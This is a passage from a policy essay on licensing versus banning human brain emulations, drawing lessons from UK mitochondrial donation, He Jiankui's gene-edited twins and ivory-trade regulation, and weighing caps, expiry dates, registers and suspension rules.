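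A few of the mother's mitochondria are usually transferred with her nuclear DNA. Five of the eight UK children born through three-person IVF had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth. The other three had 5%, 12% and 16%, which is below the level that causes disease, but two of them are girls who could pass the fault on to their own children (Callaway, 2025). The mother's share of mitochondrial DNA can also increase later, which the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, calls reversal in *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*.

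One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks carry-over alone cannot explain levels as high as 12% and 16%. If so, clinic staff cannot prevent such increases, and the expert expects that a baby will eventually be born with enough faulty DNA to be ill. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) conclude in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease. Eight children are also too few to settle the matter, because even if none of them ever develops mitochondrial disease, the true rate could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

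The licence requires the clinic to have a plan for following the children's health and to report to the HFEA every year, but families can decline follow-up. Lab Online's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation* describes assessments up to the age of five. An emulation would need checks for as long as it ran, and a holder could not have the right to decline them.

Children born under the British scheme resemble emulations in that nobody could ask for their consent before creating them. But a child is a legal person, usually has parents who love it, can leave home at 18, and has a body that nobody can copy, pause or restart. The fertility regulator can therefore hand most of its task over to parents, doctors and ordinary law after the birth, whereas an emulation regulator's main work would begin after creation. Harm would also be harder to detect in emulations, because doctors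 can measure faulty DNA in a drop of blood but nobody can measure misery in software. The British scheme is good evidence that a legislature can confine an exception to one purpose and keep it small for a decade, but it is not evidence that a licence can protect people after their creation from whoever controls them.

### He Jiankui's paperwork

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited DNA was born in 2019. The fathers had HIV, and He had tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no specific criminal penalty.

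He Jiankui had the documents that an inspector would ask for, including an ethics approval from a hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital denied approving anything, and provincial investigators concluded that he had forged the ethics papers. The parents had signed consent forms, but the form presented the work as the development of an AIDS vaccine and required couples who withdrew after implantation to repay the costs. The parents did not need gene editing to protect their children from the father's virus, because clinics could already do that by washing the sperm. The investigators also found that other people had taken blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers, whom the rules barred from fertility treatment.

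These safeguards failed because He Jiankui or his team produced the documents that should have restrained him. In Britain, people outside the clinic assessed the embryologists and decided each case. An emulation regulator should likewise collect the donor's consent itself and confirm every certificate with its supposed issuer.

Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy and did not alert the authorities. He entered the trial in a public Chinese registry only in November 2018, long after the pregnancy had begun. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry and published the story in *MIT Technology Review* before he made his announcement.

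At the end of 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, it has been a crime in China to implant gene-edited embryos. A World Health Organization committee recommended an international registry and a way to report suspected abuses.

The children gained much less from this. Officials promised medical follow-up, but nobody has published reliable information about the children's health. In 2022 the Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng were still calling for a special centre to look after them. A sentience ban that only punishes the maker would leave an illegally made emulation in the same position, or in a worse one if the police seized its hardware as evidence and switched it off. To protect the emulation, the ban would have to name a custodian, set up a fund paid for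 by the maker, and give the emulation the same exit options as a lawful one.

### Would a ban push the work elsewhere?

He Jiankui worked under a prohibition with no exception, so Chomanski could cite him as an example of a ban failing. But an exception would not have stopped him either, because no careful regulator would have approved embryo editing that the parents did not need. A licensed exception can draw people away from illegal work only if they could qualify for a license.

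Mitochondrial donation supports the same conclusion. The United States prohibits it, so doctors from a New York clinic set up in Guadalajara, Mexico, and offered to treat women for about $80,000, according to BioEdge. The FDA told the clinic to stop marketing the technique. In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (2026), law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh argues that such legal barriers harm patients and children.

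British licensing would have given some of those women a lawful alternative, but it has not ended the trade. Clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertise the technique to women without mitochondrial disease as a way to improve their chances of pregnancy. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* gives a price of more than £5,000 per embryo transfer and reports that an investigation in *Nature* found no high-quality evidence for this use. British law does not allow this use, so women go abroad for it, as they would under a ban.

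A lawful route to emulation would satisfy many dying donors, who want one run and good care, but not a company that wanted thousands of fast runs with no right to refuse work. Such a company could also move abroad more easily than a clinic, because the donor would have to travel only once, for the scan, and the files needed to run the emulation could then cross a border in a day.

Suppose that a ban leaves 100 secret emulations and that their holders mistreat half of them. Suppose also that an exception would persuade the holders of 60 to apply for licences. That would leave 40 secret emulations, of which 20 would be mistreated, 30 fewer than under the ban. If licensed holders mistreat 2% of their emulations, the total number mistreated would match the ban's once there were 1,500 licensed emulations. With 5,000, the total would be 120, more than twice as many as under the ban. If licensed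 holders mistreat 10%, the exception would do more harm than the ban once there were more than 300 licensed emulations.

Someone who also counts the good lives would accept a larger number than Metzinger, who is concerned with the total amount of suffering. An opponent could also argue that the exception would lead to more secret emulations, in which case no number would be acceptable.

The better choice will probably change over time. Tracing a human brain would now cost trillions of dollars, and nobody could hide a project of that size. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce in the early years, when emulations would also be most likely to be flawed. If the cost fell to that of a hospital operation, secret emulation would become practical and a lawful alternative would be more useful. This favours Bradley and Saad's delay at first and Chomanski's objection to a ban later.

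### Would an exception make emulation ordinary?

Rothblatt hopes that a licensed exception would protect better than a ban without one. She predicts in the IEET essay that people will want mindclones "like we want smartphones". A supporter of a full ban could quote this as a warning, because people used to emulations may stop asking whether each one consented.

Britain has not widened its exception for mitochondrial replacement therapy (MRT) since 2015. The clearest change is in how people think of the technique. Bert Smeets, who studies mitochondrial disease at Maastricht University, worries that society may regard it as completely safe, according to UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks*. A British fertility counsellor told BioNews that more patients now ask about it on the assumption that it resembles a routine sperm injection. She blamed misinformation and peer forums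 that set unrealistic expectations. Overseas clinics' advertising has reportedly confused British patients too. The first birth abroad, in Mexico in 2016, came before Britain licensed anyone, so licensing did not start the overseas trade, although the results of licensed treatment may help clinics abroad sell the technique.

Lobbying would be a greater danger for emulation than for the Newcastle programme. The National Health Service runs that programme, which treats a few dozen women and has no shareholders who want it to expand. A licence holder with thousands of working emulations would have money to lobby legislators, as well as any influence over its regulator. It could also call its emulations as witnesses. Some would sincerely ask for looser rules, perhaps so that they could run faster or have more copies. Those who had refused to work or asked to stop would be less likely to appear.

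An exception could also make unlicensed copies harder to detect. Under a complete ban, any running human emulation is evidence of a crime, but under an exception the police must find out whether it has a licence. The ivory trade may have had a similar problem after governments allowed a single legal sale of stockpiled ivory to China and Japan in 2008. The economists Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated in 2016 that illegal ivory production then rose by about 66%, partly because legal ivory made smuggled ivory easier to pass off. Other researchers dispute the estimate.

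Emulations could be easier to tell apart than tusks. The regulator could give each licensed run a code and record which machine it runs on. A stolen copy would carry the same code on a different machine, so an inspector who checked the record would know it was unlicensed. This would not catch a copy on a machine that no inspector saw.

### Limits on the exception itself

The following limits come by analogy from licensing in other fields. Nobody appears to have proposed them for a consent exception, though Metzinger put an end date on his moratorium.

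| Limit | Would it have mattered for British mitochondrial donation? | Would it have mattered for He Jiankui? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on numbers | No. Few patients qualified, and one clinic treated them. | No. He asked no regulator for a place. |
| A fixed expiry date | Yes. It would have forced an earlier public account of the results. | No. He had no permission that could expire. |
| A public register | Yes. The public would have heard of the births sooner. | Partly. A registry exposed him, but too late to prevent the pregnancy. |
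| Automatic suspension after a breach | No. There is no known serious breach. | No. He had no licence to suspend. |

A cap matters more for emulations because a holder can copy them. It should limit experienced time, since a limit on donors would still let Ines's company start 100 runs. If a country allowed 1,000 years of experience per calendar year, those 100 runs at 10 times normal speed would use the whole allowance. An auction of places would favour companies like hers. A lottery that gave each winning donor one run at normal speed would be fairer, and the losers' scans could wait in storage. Australia's approach to mitochondrial donation is narrower. It allows the technique only in research and clinical trials, and has offered up to $15 million for a trial at a single clinic, according to Kennedys' *Advancement in assisted reproductive technology*.

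An expiry date would make the legislature look at the evidence again. The HFEA licensed a Newcastle clinic to carry out mitochondrial donation in 2017, but confirmed only in 2023 that children had been born. It gave the number as "fewer than five", according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’*, and the full results took two more years. A five-year limit would have made Parliament review the scheme in 2022, with at most four children to judge by. Too short a limit could therefore end a good scheme for lack of evidence.

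For emulations, only the permission to start new runs should expire. If permission to keep running expired, the state would be threatening to switch people off, and license holders could use that threat to win every renewal. Companies might also rush out badly tested emulations before the deadline, so the legislature should vote on renewal at least two years before it.

The register should list each holder, its number of runs, their speed, and how many were faulty or refused to ratify their creation. It could leave out donors' names and the addresses of data centres, which would help thieves. He Jiankui's late registration suggests also barring data centres from running unregistered emulations. Holders would then have to register before the first run, and would need an accomplice to avoid doing so.

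Automatic suspension would take the decision away from a regulator that might be reluctant to offend a large holder. But if it followed every breach, it would have suspended a third of Britain's animal research establishments in 2024. They had reported most of the breaches themselves, and few would keep doing so if it got them closed down. Suspension should be automatic only for acts that a holder could hardly commit by accident, such as hiding a run, falsifying a log or restarting an emulation that had refused.

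Suspension should stop new runs, copying and paid work, while the deposit continues to pay for the care of existing emulations. A holder that reported a power failure or a missed visit would go through an ordinary investigation, in which an inspector could decide how serious the incident was.
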